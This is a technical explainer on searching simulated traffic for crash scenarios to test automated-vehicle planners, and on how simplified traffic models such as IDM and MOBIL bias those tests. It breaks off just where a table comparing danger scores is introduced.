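# Searching for dangerous driving scenarios with simplified traffic models, and how realistic the resulting tests are

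## What the search looks for, and why random testing does not find it

Developers of automated vehicles, which are cars and trucks driven by software, need to know in which traffic situations a vehicle would crash, both before it goes on the road and again after each software change. Much of this testing happens in simulation, where a computer puts a virtual copy of the vehicle on a virtual road, moves other cars and pedestrians around it and records the outcome. Most simulated drives end uneventfully, so developers often let a search algorithm choose the situations. The algorithm tries one situation after another and uses each result to steer towards more dangerous ones. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists search as one of three established sources of test situations, alongside expert knowledge and recorded driving.

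The vehicle under test is the *ego vehicle*, and its *planner* is the part of its software that determines its path and speed. Every other road user in the simulation is a *simulated agent*, and a *traffic model* determines how the agents move. A traffic model can be a one-line formula or a neural network trained on recorded driving. The choice matters because a planner can only fail against behaviour that the traffic model can produce.

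The easiest way to get lifelike behaviour is to copy it. In *log replay*, simulated agents repeat trajectories that sensors recorded on a real road. These movements are realistic only in the circumstances of the original drive. If the recorded driver eased off gently when a car pulled in ahead, but the planner under test brakes harder, the recorded car behind keeps to its old trajectory and hits the back of the ego vehicle. That crash is an artefact, because a real driver behind would have braked too. In *closed-loop simulation*, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next, so the car behind slows down if the traffic model is reactive. Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* that most recordings contain little interaction between road users.

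Carmakers are still partway through the move to reactive, closed-loop tests. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 published testing methods to 21 practitioners at a long-established automotive company. Many of the company's scenarios still came from logs, and its engineers could not freely query or modify them. They were working on the move.

### From "a car cuts in" to something a computer can run

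A search algorithm needs numbers to vary, so a description such as "a car cuts in" must first be turned into parameters. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes three levels of scenario. A *functional scenario* is a description in ordinary language. A *logical scenario* turns that description into parameters, each with a range of allowed values. A *concrete scenario* takes one value from each range, and it is the only one of the three that can be executed.

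In one example, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend. A range of curve radii describes the bend, a range of widths describes the lanes, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. A developer can also specify probability distributions for these ranges and correlations between them (lane width goes with curve radius, for instance), but neither is required. What a result means depends heavily on whether the developer specifies them.

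A motorway cut-in is a simpler case. The ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and a car travelling at 22 m/s in the next lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane ahead of it. The search can set the gap, which is the distance from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the other car's rear bumper when that car enters the lane.

| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car moves into the ego vehicle's lane on a motorway |
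| Logical | Ego vehicle at 30 m/s, other car at 22 m/s, gap anywhere from 2 to 150 m |
| Concrete | The same speeds, gap of 20 m |

Industry uses the middle level, logical scenarios, in practice. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that specified logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system based on a UN regulation. The same paper separates concrete scenarios that fix only attributes from those that fix whole trajectories, a difference that is easy to overlook in closed-loop simulation. An initial gap of 20 m fixes only how the run begins. The rest depends on the planner, and if the agents react, two planners that start with the same gap will face different traffic a few seconds later. A full *scenario* therefore has to include the road layout, the starting states of all road users and what the simulated agents then do.

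Realistic logical scenarios have more than one free parameter. *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019) describes a motorway scenario in which the ego vehicle should change lanes around three other cars. Each of these cars has a starting position (0 to 300 m), a start time (0 to 3 s) and a target speed (80 to 140 km/h), and the second car also changes lanes at a time between 6 and 13 s. This fairly ordinary scenario therefore has ten parameters. Most combinations of their values are useless as tests. In some, the ego vehicle never changes lanes, and in others the second car changes lanes several seconds too late to matter.

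### Three million runs for one crash

The obvious approach is to draw parameter values at random and wait for a crash. Let *p* be the probability that one random run ends in a crash. The chance that *n* independent runs all end safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one crash is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

If one run in a million ends in a crash, a developer needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

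If each run covers 20 seconds of driving and the driving software runs no faster than real time, one computer needs almost two years to finish the runs. A hundred computers need a week, which a large company can afford. But that week would produce three crashes on average, quite possibly three versions of the same one, and the developers may have changed the software in the meantime.

A random test could plausibly have only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a crash. Suppose that a crash in the ten-parameter scenario happens only when every parameter lies in the worst quarter of its range. Uniform random sampling then hits the dangerous region with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) uses the same order of magnitude for safety-critical behaviour in traffic. Its argument applies to training as well as testing. Liu and Feng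 prove, under an independence assumption, that when only a fraction ρ of the samples is informative, an average over all samples has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an average over the informative ones. At ρ = 10⁻⁶, almost all of the computation goes to samples that add only noise.

Testing a systematic grid is also impractical, because ten values for each of ten parameters require ten billion runs. This problem has long been known as the "curse of dimensionality". In Liu and Feng's view, the real difficulty of automated driving is that rare events must be found in a space with very many dimensions.

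On real roads the same arithmetic applies, with miles in place of runs. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, concluded that demonstrating reliability by test driving would take hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the report, gives its best-known figure: a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is 3/*p* again. Such a distance looked out of reach in 2016 but no longer does, since the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Waymo puts its rate of crashes with serious injury at 0.01 per million miles, against 0.23 for human drivers on comparable surface streets.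 That is strong evidence about the overall rate, but it became available only after deployment, and it comes from about three serious crashes, which are too few to show much about which situations the software handles badly.

Random testing works when the dangerous region is large. Suppose the gap is the only parameter in the cut-in, and a slow planner reacts after one second and then brakes at 4 m/s². At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the gap shrinks by 8 m before the ego vehicle starts to brake and by another 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 m while it sheds the speed difference. The ego vehicle therefore hits the other car whenever the initial gap is below 16 m. Gaps this short make up nearly a tenth of the range from 2 to 150 m, so about thirty random draws are enough for a 95% chance of a crash. The argument for search depends on scenarios with better planners and more parameters.

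### The search loop

Hauer and colleagues describe the procedure that nearly all of these methods share. The steps below apply it to the cut-in and the sluggish planner.

1. *Propose.* The algorithm starts from a few scenarios, which may be random, left over from earlier tests or written by an expert. Say it begins with gaps of 120, 70 and 30 m.
2. *Simulate.* The planner drives the ego vehicle through each of them.
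3. *Score.* A *danger score* turns each run into one number. Here it is the smallest distance between the two cars: 104, 54 and 14 m.
4. *Propose again.* Smaller gaps gave smaller distances, so the algorithm tries 20 m and gets 4 m. It tries 12 m, and the ego vehicle hits the other car at a closing speed of just under 6 m/s.
5. *Stop.* The loop ends when it has used up its budget of runs or computing time, or when the algorithm no longer finds anything worse. A developer who wants only a single crash can stop at the first.

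*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the search as looking for the input **x** that minimises a cost function *c*(**x**). Any **x** with *c*(**x**) below a safety threshold ε counts as a failure. The surveyed methods treat the driving software as a black box, which means they only need to run the planner and require no information about how it works.

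The search depends on the graded score in step 3, which makes near misses useful for guiding it. If runs were scored only as "crash" or "no crash", those at 120, 70 and 30 m would all score the same, and nothing would steer the algorithm towards smaller gaps. Hauer and colleagues make this point about scenarios that miss the purpose of the test, such as those in which the ego vehicle never changes lanes. If all of these receive the same score, the optimiser does no better than random selection. A graded score also avoids some questions about what counts as correct driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a vehicle that runs a red light to avoid an out-of-control truck. A continuous measure of safety can be applied without deciding whether that was correct.

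Mondelli and colleagues compared a guided search with well-spread random sampling on a planner that had to change to the right-hand lane near one other car. Each method had 75 runs per starting position. With the other car in front, the guided search produced collisions in 16% of runs and random sampling produced none. The figures were 35% and 12% with the other car ahead and to the right, and 21% and 3% with it behind. The guided search had a clear advantage, although the collisions were not extremely rare. The planner assumed that other cars always hold their lane and speed, and the test could violate that assumption.

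A search that stops without finding a crash does not prove that the ego vehicle is safe throughout the scenario space. That would require the search to have found the worst scenario in the space, which no practical budget guarantees. Developers also cannot assume that a vehicle which copes with a hard case will cope with easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight openly available driving systems for this consistency and for a related property, that a system able to complete a manoeuvre can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight lacked these properties. A planner may pass with a 20 m gap and fail with a 35 m gap because it switches from braking to swerving somewhere in between, and a search that narrows in on small gaps will miss that failure.

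### Three meanings of "realistic"

Suppose the search also controls what the other car does after cutting in, and it finds a scenario in which the car enters the lane at 20 m and brakes at 8 m/s² to a standstill, and the ego vehicle runs into it. Is this scenario realistic?

It is *physically possible*, since an ordinary car on dry asphalt can brake that hard. Whether it is *plausible as human behaviour* depends on the reason for braking, which the simulation may not include. Almost nobody would brake that hard on an empty motorway, but almost everybody would if a deer ran into the road. Mondelli and colleagues defend one of their own findings this way. Their planner hit a braking car, and they suggest that the car braked for an animal. The third sense is whether the scenario is *as frequent as in real traffic*. Even with the deer, it is very rare on real roads, but a search may return it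 400 times in 500 runs because it produces the danger the search is designed to find.

One can judge whether a single scenario is possible and whether a person might behave that way, but frequency is a property of a whole set of scenarios or a range of parameter values. A collection can therefore badly misrepresent traffic even if every scenario in it is plausible.

Which sense a developer needs depends on the task. Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Finding any failure requires only a limit on what the agents may do. Mondelli and colleagues let the user set that limit anywhere from behaviour that obeys traffic rules to everything physics permits. The other two tasks also require a probability for each behaviour, from experts or from data, and an estimate of the crash rate is only as accurate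 as those probabilities. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing* addresses the last task by estimating the probability that a safety measure falls below a threshold under standard traffic conditions. Its main measure is the smallest *time to collision* (TTC), the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. In the cut-in at 20 m, the TTC starts at 20/8 = 2.5 s.

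People who call tests unrealistic often mean different things. Realism was a central concern for the practitioners in *From Research to Practice*. They doubted that altering individual camera pixels produces anything a real camera would record, which is an objection about physics. They said that methods that reward any broken requirement, such as speeding, needed extra constraints to keep the scenarios plausible. They generally preferred methods that learn the distribution of scenarios from real data, which begins to address how often those scenarios occur.

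### Failing a good vehicle, passing a bad one

A cut-in search that minimises distance will continue past 12 m to the smallest gap in the range, 2 m, because the score does not penalise small gaps. At 2 m the ego vehicle would have to brake at 8²/(2 × 2) = 16 m/s² from the instant the other car appears, far more than the tyres of an ordinary car can deliver. Every vehicle that stays in its lane fails this test, so we learn nothing about the planner from the failure.

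Li and colleagues call this a *false rejection*, meaning that the test fails a vehicle that could not reasonably have passed. They consider it common, and argue that most methods that search for critical situations ignore the vehicle's limits, in particular how hard it can accelerate and brake. Some methods also use agents that cut across the road without warning or break traffic rules. Whether a failure counts as a false rejection depends on what a vehicle could reasonably have handled. A physical limit is the most lenient standard, since it excludes only crashes that the vehicle could not physically have avoided. The crash at 12 m was avoidable by that standard. A planner that reacted in half a second and braked at 6 m/s² would have needed less than 10 m, so this crash does point to a weakness.

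A *false acceptance* is the opposite error, in which the vehicle passes a test that does not reveal its weakness. At a gap of 150 m, a planner that took five seconds to respond would still have 110 m left and could match the other car's speed by slowing at 0.3 m/s², which most drivers would not notice. Nearly any other planner would pass too. Li and colleagues give the example of a green light that the ego vehicle can pass without changing speed. Careful and reckless planners behave identically there, so passing does not distinguish between them. Li and colleagues want a test to force a visible change of behaviour and check that the change occurs.

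### What the simple traffic model costs

The traffic model can also cause both errors, even when the gap is well chosen, and more runs with the same model would not correct them. The car in the cut-in example follows a very simple model in which it changes lanes and then holds 22 m/s whatever happens. Many real drivers who saw a car closing fast in the mirror would speed up or abandon the lane change, so some of the crashes at 12 m would not happen on a road. Counting those crashes against the planner is a false rejection. Other drivers would cut in and then brake for a queue. The simulated car never does this, so a planner that responds badly to the braking can still pass, which is a false acceptance.

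Developers accept simplified traffic models because a search needs many runs and needs to control them. A rule such as the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the speed difference, takes very little computation. It has only a few numbers for an algorithm to adjust, and after a crash an engineer can use the formula to work out why the other car behaved as it did. However, simplified models of human behaviour limit how realistic the resulting tests can be, an objection Mondelli and colleagues raise against earlier search methods.

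To keep the number of parameters small without using a crude driver model, Mondelli and colleagues use a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The search chooses only the other car's destination, and the network predicts how a person would drive there. This leaves a different gap in coverage, because the network models the most likely behaviour well but is poor at behaviour outside its training data. They note that such behaviour causes a share of accidents too large to neglect. The method also doesn't account for drunk, distracted or panicking drivers, since it assumes that only a driver's destination is uncertain. They expect that a thorough test will have to combine learned models with simpler hand-written ones.

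## The simple models that move the other road users

Anyone who builds a search has to decide how much each simulated agent reacts to the ego vehicle and how much of the agent's movement the search controls. The table lists seven simple models in common use, from least to most reactive. The *kinematic bicycle model* describes how a car moves for a given steering angle and acceleration, and *MOBIL* is a rule for deciding when to change lanes.

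| Model | What the search can vary | What the agent reacts to | What it can never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path and speed profile | Start time, path, speed along the path | Nothing | Brake or swerve for the ego vehicle |
| Constant velocity | Starting position, speed, direction | Nothing | Change speed or direction |
| Scripted manoeuvre with a trigger | Trigger condition, duration, final speed | The trigger condition, once | Abandon the manoeuvre |
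| Kinematic bicycle model | Steering and acceleration at every time step | Nothing by itself | Slide sideways or turn on the spot |
| Steady walk with random accelerations | Acceleration in two directions at every time step | Nothing by itself | Stop because a car is coming |
| IDM | Five driving-style parameters, starting state | The gap to the car ahead and that car's speed | Overlook the car ahead, or leave the lane |
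| MOBIL, added to IDM | Politeness, braking limit, threshold | The nearest cars ahead and behind in both lanes | Knowingly force a car behind to brake beyond the limit |

### Agents that follow a plan

In log replay, the fixed path and speed profile come from a recording. A developer can also draw the path by hand and let the search shift the start time or scale the speeds. A constant-velocity agent needs only a starting position, a speed and a direction. The car in the cut-in example became a constant-velocity agent after changing lanes.

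These agents suit tests in which the other road user plausibly would not react, such as a driver who has not seen a red light. They work badly behind the ego vehicle, where they all cause the same artificial rear-end crashes as log replay. A developer can discard every crash in which the ego vehicle is hit from behind, but that also discards those a planner causes by braking hard for no reason.

A scripted agent drives along until some condition holds, then reacts once with a fixed manoeuvre such as a lane change. *Scene-Extrapolation* (Zipfl, Schütt and Zöllner, 2024) describes how this can go wrong with a merging car. One planner meets the car at a critical moment, but another has already passed the on-ramp, so the test is irrelevant to it.

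The outcome of a cut-in scripted by time depends heavily on the planner's speed. Suppose the other car changes lanes after five seconds, and the developer has set the timing so that a planner driving at 30 m/s is 20 m behind it at that moment. A planner driving at 25 m/s will be 25 m further back, with a comfortable gap of 45 m. One driving at 35 m/s will already be alongside, and the other car will steer into its side. A distance trigger ("change lanes when the ego vehicle is 20 m behind") avoids this problem, but a cautious planner that never comes within 20 m will never trigger the manoeuvre. If the developer counts that run as a pass, the result is misleading because the cut-in never happened.

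### Choosing every movement

The search can also drive an agent directly. The kinematic bicycle model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither slips. With *x* and *y* as the position of the rear wheel, ψ as the heading, *v* as the speed, *L* as the distance between the wheels, φ as the steering angle and *u* as the acceleration, the car moves according to

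d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos ψ, d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin ψ, dψ/d*t* = (*v*/*L*) tan φ, d*v*/d*t* = *u*.

The search picks φ and *u* at every time step. This allows nearly any manoeuvre a car could perform, including many that no driver would choose. At ten steps per second, the search must pick 400 numbers per agent for a 20-second run.

The equations don't model a driver, so any reaction to the ego vehicle has to come from the search. They also don't model tyre grip. A car with *L* = 2.7 m that steers by 5° at 30 m/s would need a sideways acceleration of *v*² tan φ / *L* ≈ 29 m/s², about three times what ordinary tyres can provide. To stay below 8 m/s² at that speed, the search must keep the steering angle under 1.4°. A fixed steering limit for all speeds will either allow physically impossible swerves on the motorway or prevent cars from turning at a junction.

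Pedestrians can stop or turn within a step, so a simpler model is enough for them. The simulated pedestrian walks at a steady speed, and at every time step the model adds a small random acceleration forwards and sideways, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. A search algorithm chooses these accelerations instead of drawing them at random, and the distribution then shows how unlikely its choices are. Adaptive stress testing, a search method based on reinforcement learning, has used this kind of pedestrian model.

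That measure depends heavily on the assumption that each draw is independent of the last. A pedestrian who decides to cross might accelerate sideways by one standard deviation for two seconds, or 20 steps. An acceleration of that size is unremarkable in any single step, but it is e^(−0.5) times as likely as no acceleration. Over 20 steps the factors multiply to e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the model treats an ordinary decision to cross as very unlikely. It also leaves out that people look for traffic, which is why most of them do not step in front of cars.

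### The Intelligent Driver Model

IDM agents do react continuously, though only to the car ahead. The model sets the acceleration of a car as

d*v*/d*t* = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²], where *s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*)).

Here *v* is the car's own speed, *s* is the gap from its front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead, and Δ*v* is *v* minus the speed of the car ahead. The gap the driver wants is *s*\*. The exponent δ, usually 4, determines how the acceleration fades as the car approaches its desired speed. The other five symbols describe a driving style, and Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, suggest values for four kinds of driver.

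| Parameter | Normal | Timid | Aggressive | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed *v*₀ (km/h) | 120 | 100 | 140 | 85 |
| Time gap *T* (s) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Minimum gap *s*₀ (m) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum acceleration *a* (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Comfortable braking *b* (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

On an empty road, *s* is very large, so the last term in the bracket is close to zero and the car accelerates towards *v*₀. As the car closes in on another, *s*\* grows and *s* shrinks until the last term dominates and the car brakes.

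Treiber and Kesting's textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* explains how the IDM brakes for a stationary obstacle. A car at speed *v* and distance *s* from the obstacle needs a constant deceleration of at least *v*²/(2*s*) to stop in time. If we ignore the smaller terms, the IDM brakes at the square of that value divided by the comfortable deceleration *b*. With *b* = 1.5 m/s², a car that needs 1 m/s² brakes at only 0.7 m/s², and one that needs 3 m/s² brakes at 6 m/s². The car therefore brakes less than it needs to while there is time and more than it needs to in an emergency, and in both cases the required deceleration moves towards *b*.

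### A car 16 metres ahead

A cut-in disturbs this scheme because the gap *s* changes in a single step. The agent has no input from the neighbouring lane, so it cannot respond to an indicator or a car drifting towards the line. When the simulator registers the other car as the new leader, *s* drops from perhaps 100 m to 16 m.

Take an IDM car at 30 m/s and a new leader at 22 m/s. The desired speed is 33.3 m/s, the time gap 1.5 s, the minimum gap 2 m, the acceleration 1 m/s² and the comfortable braking 1.5 m/s². The desired gap is

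*s*\* = 2 + 30 × 1.5 + 30 × 8 / (2√1.5) ≈ 2 + 45 + 98 = 145 m,

and the acceleration is

d*v*/d*t* = 1 − (30/33.3)⁴ − (145/16)² ≈ 1 − 0.66 − 82.1 ≈ −82 m/s².

Treiber and Kesting put emergency braking at up to 10 m/s² on a dry road and about 6 m/s² on a wet one, so no car can brake this hard. Such hard braking is also unnecessary, because if the car ahead holds its speed, the IDM car needs only 8²/(2 × 16) = 2 m/s² to avoid a collision.

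Treiber and Kesting attribute the exaggerated braking to the model's design, which aims to avoid a crash even if the car ahead suddenly brakes to a standstill. Human drivers usually trust that it won't. The same chapter describes a variant for adaptive cruise control that also calculates how much braking would be needed if both cars kept their present acceleration, and moderates its response accordingly. In this example the variant brakes at about 4.3 m/s², which is firm but possible. It needs one more parameter and the acceleration of the car ahead.

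### What a braking limit does to the test

Simulators usually cap acceleration and braking. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, part of a small open-source driving simulator, clips every acceleration to between −6 and 6 m/s². In the traffic simulator SUMO, braking for passenger cars defaults to 4.5 m/s², which is a hard limit in the standard traffic model but a looser one in the IDM. Without some limit, an agent would lose 8 m/s in a tenth of a second, and any planner following it would face a vehicle that slows as suddenly as if it had hit a wall.

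Capping the deceleration makes the motion physically possible, but the car still doesn't brake like a human driver. With a limit of 8 m/s², the IDM car in the example brakes fully for one second, until it matches the other car's speed. By then the gap has shrunk to 12 m, far below the formula's desired gap of 35 m at 22 m/s, so the car keeps braking until it is travelling at slightly under 20 m/s. The formula gives a deceleration above 8 m/s² at every gap below about 50 m, so the car starts with the same emergency braking whether the other car cuts in at 5 m or at 45 m. At 45 m, most drivers would just ease off the accelerator.

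The effect on the verdict depends on where the ego vehicle is. If it follows the IDM car, its planner must handle an emergency stop that a human driver in front would not have made, so a crash may lead to a false rejection.

When the ego vehicle cuts in, the simulation underestimates the danger instead. An IDM car with a braking limit of 8 m/s² brakes at once and needs a gap of only 8²/(2 × 8) = 4 m to lose the 8 m/s speed difference. A driver with the same brakes and a one-second reaction time needs 12 m. A planner that pulls in front of faster traffic with 4 to 12 m to spare will therefore cause crashes on the road that don't occur in simulation.

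The result also depends on the braking limit. With a limit of 4.5 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the IDM car needs a gap of 7.1 m instead of 4 m to avoid a crash. Crashes that a search reports at gaps of 5 or 6 m may therefore come from the simulator's settings.

Developers often choose the IDM because it is collision-free, but capping its braking removes that guarantee. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues, 2021) shows that once braking is limited, the following car can run into the leader and even pass through it. The equations keep running after a collision, so the simulator needs a separate collision check.

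The unmodified formula has its own defects at short range. A stopped car with less than *s*₀ in front of it starts to reverse. In one example from Albeaik and colleagues, a car that starts at rest 1 m behind another stationary car accelerates backwards until its speed becomes infinite after 1.06 seconds. One of their repairs sets the acceleration to zero whenever a stationary car is closer than *s*₀. They note that the starting positions that cause these problems may occur often in simulations with lane changes and on-ramps. A search for dangerous situations will try short gaps more often than most simulations do.

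### Built for traffic jams

The IDM was designed to explain how jams form at bottlenecks such as on-ramps, hills and closed lanes, which helps explain its weakness in emergencies. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) studied about 100 traffic breakdowns on German motorways and simulated representative ones. The simulations used identical cars in a single lane, and their only traffic data were the flows and speeds measured at the two ends of the road section. By varying one parameter, the time gap, they reproduced the observed kinds of congestion, including stop-and-go waves that travel backwards at about 15 km/h. Whether a particular driver brakes at 3 or 6 m/s² when somebody cuts in hardly matters for explaining such jams.

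Researchers have since fitted the model to individual drivers. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, used three drives in Stuttgart city traffic, each four to seven minutes long, recorded by a car with a radar sensor. They let the simulated car follow the recorded leader and adjusted the five parameters until its gap matched the real one as closely as possible. The remaining error was between 11% and 29%. When they used the parameters from one drive to predict another, the error was between 27% and 41%.

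Part of this error would remain even with the best parameters, because the same person doesn't drive exactly the same way each time. One driver stopped at three red lights and left gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 m.

The IDM compares well with other car-following models. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) compared five models on recordings of 42 drivers, and the IDM had the lowest average error and produced no collisions. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) fitted the IDM and one other model to American trajectory data and found neither clearly better. Errors ranged from 8.3% to 12.5% in one version of the task and from 12.8% to 32.4% in a harder one.

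A calibrated IDM follows other cars about as well as a five-parameter formula can. This is some evidence that it can stand in for ordinary traffic, but very little that it can be trusted in a near-crash, because everyday recordings contain few near-crashes. The Stuttgart data did not determine *b*, the parameter that matters most in hard braking, and the best-fitting values ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 m/s². In the 16 m cut-in, with everything else unchanged, those two values give braking of about 160 and 46 m/s². No car can brake that hard, so after capping, both values produce the same stop.

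### Changing lanes with MOBIL

The IDM never leaves its lane, so simulators often pair it with MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". MOBIL uses the IDM itself to predict how everyone would accelerate before and after the change. Call the car that is considering the change *c*, the car that would then be behind it *n*, and the car now behind it *o*. A plain *a* stands for an acceleration without the lane change and *ã* for one with it. In the form used in *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022), the car changes lanes if both of these conditions hold:

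- *ã*ₙ ≥ −*b*_safe (the new follower does not have to brake too hard)
- (*ã*_c − *a*_c) + *p* [(*ã*ₙ − *a*ₙ) + (*ã*ₒ − *a*ₒ)] > Δ*a*_th (the change is worthwhile)

The braking limit *b*_safe is about 4 m/s² in Kesting and colleagues' description, and the threshold Δ*a*_th stops cars from changing lanes for trivial gains. The politeness factor *p* sets how much the other drivers count. Suppose a lane change would raise car *c*'s acceleration by 0.5 m/s², lower the new follower's by 0.8 and raise the old follower's by 0.1, with a threshold of 0.2. With *p* = 0, the car changes lanes because 0.5 exceeds 0.2. With *p* = 0.5, half of the followers' net loss of 0.7 is subtracted from the car's gain, which leaves 0.15, so the car stays in its lane. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) also allows negative values of *p* for aggressive drivers, who count another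 driver's loss as a gain.

The braking limit applies even at the most aggressive setting. *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) states that the aim is for an accident-free car-following model to remain accident-free when lane changes are added.

That aim conflicts with the purpose of a search. Suppose a MOBIL agent travelling at 22 m/s considers moving in front of the ego vehicle, which is travelling at 30 m/s. The agent predicts the ego vehicle's response with the IDM parameters from the earlier example. With *b*_safe = 4 m/s², the rule forbids the change at any gap below about 70 m. Raising the limit to 10 m/s², the most that dry tyres allow, still rules out gaps below 45 m. The slow planner from the first cut-in example crashes only at gaps under 16 m, so these agents will never produce a cut-in that makes it crash, however many runs the search makes. To allow a cut-in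 at 16 m, the developer would have to set *b*_safe to 82 m/s², a value at which the rule no longer describes a driver's behaviour.

### What these models leave out

Real drivers sometimes look away from the road. If the ego vehicle brakes hard from 30 m/s and the driver 47 m behind spends the next two seconds reading a message, the car behind travels 60 m before it starts to brake. It then hits the ego vehicle if both cars brake equally hard. An IDM car in the same position responds immediately and stops in time. A planner that brakes hard for shadows or plastic bags can therefore get through thousands of simulated runs without being hit.

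Even attentive drivers take time to react, but the IDM has no reaction time. Treiber and Kesting remark that it resembles adaptive cruise control more than a person. A developer can add a delay, and Treiber and Kesting suggest a longer one for sleepy drivers. Ordinary driving data are little help in choosing its length, however. When Kesting and Treiber added a reaction time to their fitted model, the fit did not improve, and long delays caused collisions. They conclude that drivers make up for their reaction time by anticipating what the car ahead will do. This works when traffic is predictable, but drivers can anticipate little in a sudden cut-in, so the delay matters again.

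Drivers also misjudge one another. A person may see an indicator left on by mistake and expect a turn, or wrongly assume that an approaching car will slow down. MOBIL agents predict other cars with a formula and act on exact positions and speeds. Their predictions of the ego vehicle can be wrong, because its planner may not behave like the IDM, but the error is the same every time and nearly always on the cautious side.

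Negotiation between lanes is largely missing as well. A driver who sees somebody waiting to merge may slow down to open a gap, or close it on purpose. An IDM agent does neither, because its formula does not include cars in the next lane. MOBIL's politeness only affects whether the agent itself changes lanes. In the Farama Foundation's simulator, a hand-written rule makes an agent give up a lane change if another car close ahead is already moving into the same lane, which covers one common conflict. The tests therefore wrongly favor a planner that forces its way in, because the car behind brakes instantly and perfectly. A planner that relies on people letting it in may wait forever at a simulated on-ramp.

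The models' designers acknowledge these limits. Treiber and Kesting write that traffic-flow models describe normal conditions, while accidents almost always result from exceptional mistakes that the models don't cover. Kesting and colleagues accept that simulated cars sometimes collide, but see no explanatory or predictive power in those collisions.

A crash with an IDM agent can still be useful if the agent drives normally and the planner makes the mistake, because the test then uses the model roughly as its designers intended. The result is harder to trust when the crash depends on how the agent behaves in the last two seconds before impact.

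### The case for keeping them

Simple models are fast. In 2000, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing could simulate about 100,000 IDM cars in real time on an ordinary workstation. Zipfl and colleagues' mixture of rule-based and learned agents took an average of half a second per scenario, mostly to run the neural networks. This speed matters most when developers test the planner alone in a lightweight simulator. If the complete driving software runs only in real time, a 20-second scenario takes 20 seconds with any traffic model, and a difference of half a second is unimportant.

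Repeatability is a stronger argument. The IDM has no random element, so the same starting state and the same planner produce the same run. An engineer who has fixed a fault can replay the crash and know that any difference comes from the new software. A learned model can also produce the same run again if the developer fixes its random numbers, but retraining it changes the traffic in every old test.

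Simple models also make failures easy to explain. After a crash involving the IDM car above, an engineer can compare the desired gap of 145 m with the actual gap of 16 m, see why the car made an emergency stop, and decide within minutes whether the planner or the formula was at fault. If a neural network controls the car, answering the same question can take substantial research.

The Intelligent-Driver Model (IDM) has few parameters, and people can judge whether their values are realistic. Three IDM cars have 15 driving-style parameters between them, while three cars driven through the bicycle model for 20 seconds have 1,200 numbers to choose. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, a guide to an online traffic simulator, gives realistic time gaps from 2 s down to 0.8 s, sometimes less, and realistic accelerations from 0.8 to 2.5 m/s². A developer can use such ranges as the limits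 of a search.

A developer can also mix the models by having the search control one challenging car, using a script or the bicycle model with limits on what the car may do, while IDM agents fill the rest of the road. The dangerous manoeuvre then no longer has to satisfy MOBIL's rules, and the surrounding traffic still brakes for queues. The developer still needs to choose the braking limit and reaction time of any agent close to the ego vehicle carefully, and it is worth rerunning each crash with other plausible values to see whether it still happens.

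## Scoring danger and excluding crashes no driver could avoid

A search moves toward scenarios with better danger scores, so a poorly chosen score can waste thousands of runs. The cut-in search scored each run by the smallest distance between the two cars. That worked because there was only one other car, it always ended up in the ego vehicle's lane, and the initial closing speed was always the same. In denser traffic, the same score would rate a lot of ordinary driving as dangerous.

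### Distance, time and braking

The usual alternatives are TTC and the braking required. For two cars in one lane, TTC is the gap *s* divided by the closing speed Δ*v*. The braking required is Δ*v*²/(2*s*), the constant deceleration that brings the closing speed to zero just as the gap closes. The table compares the three scores in five situations.

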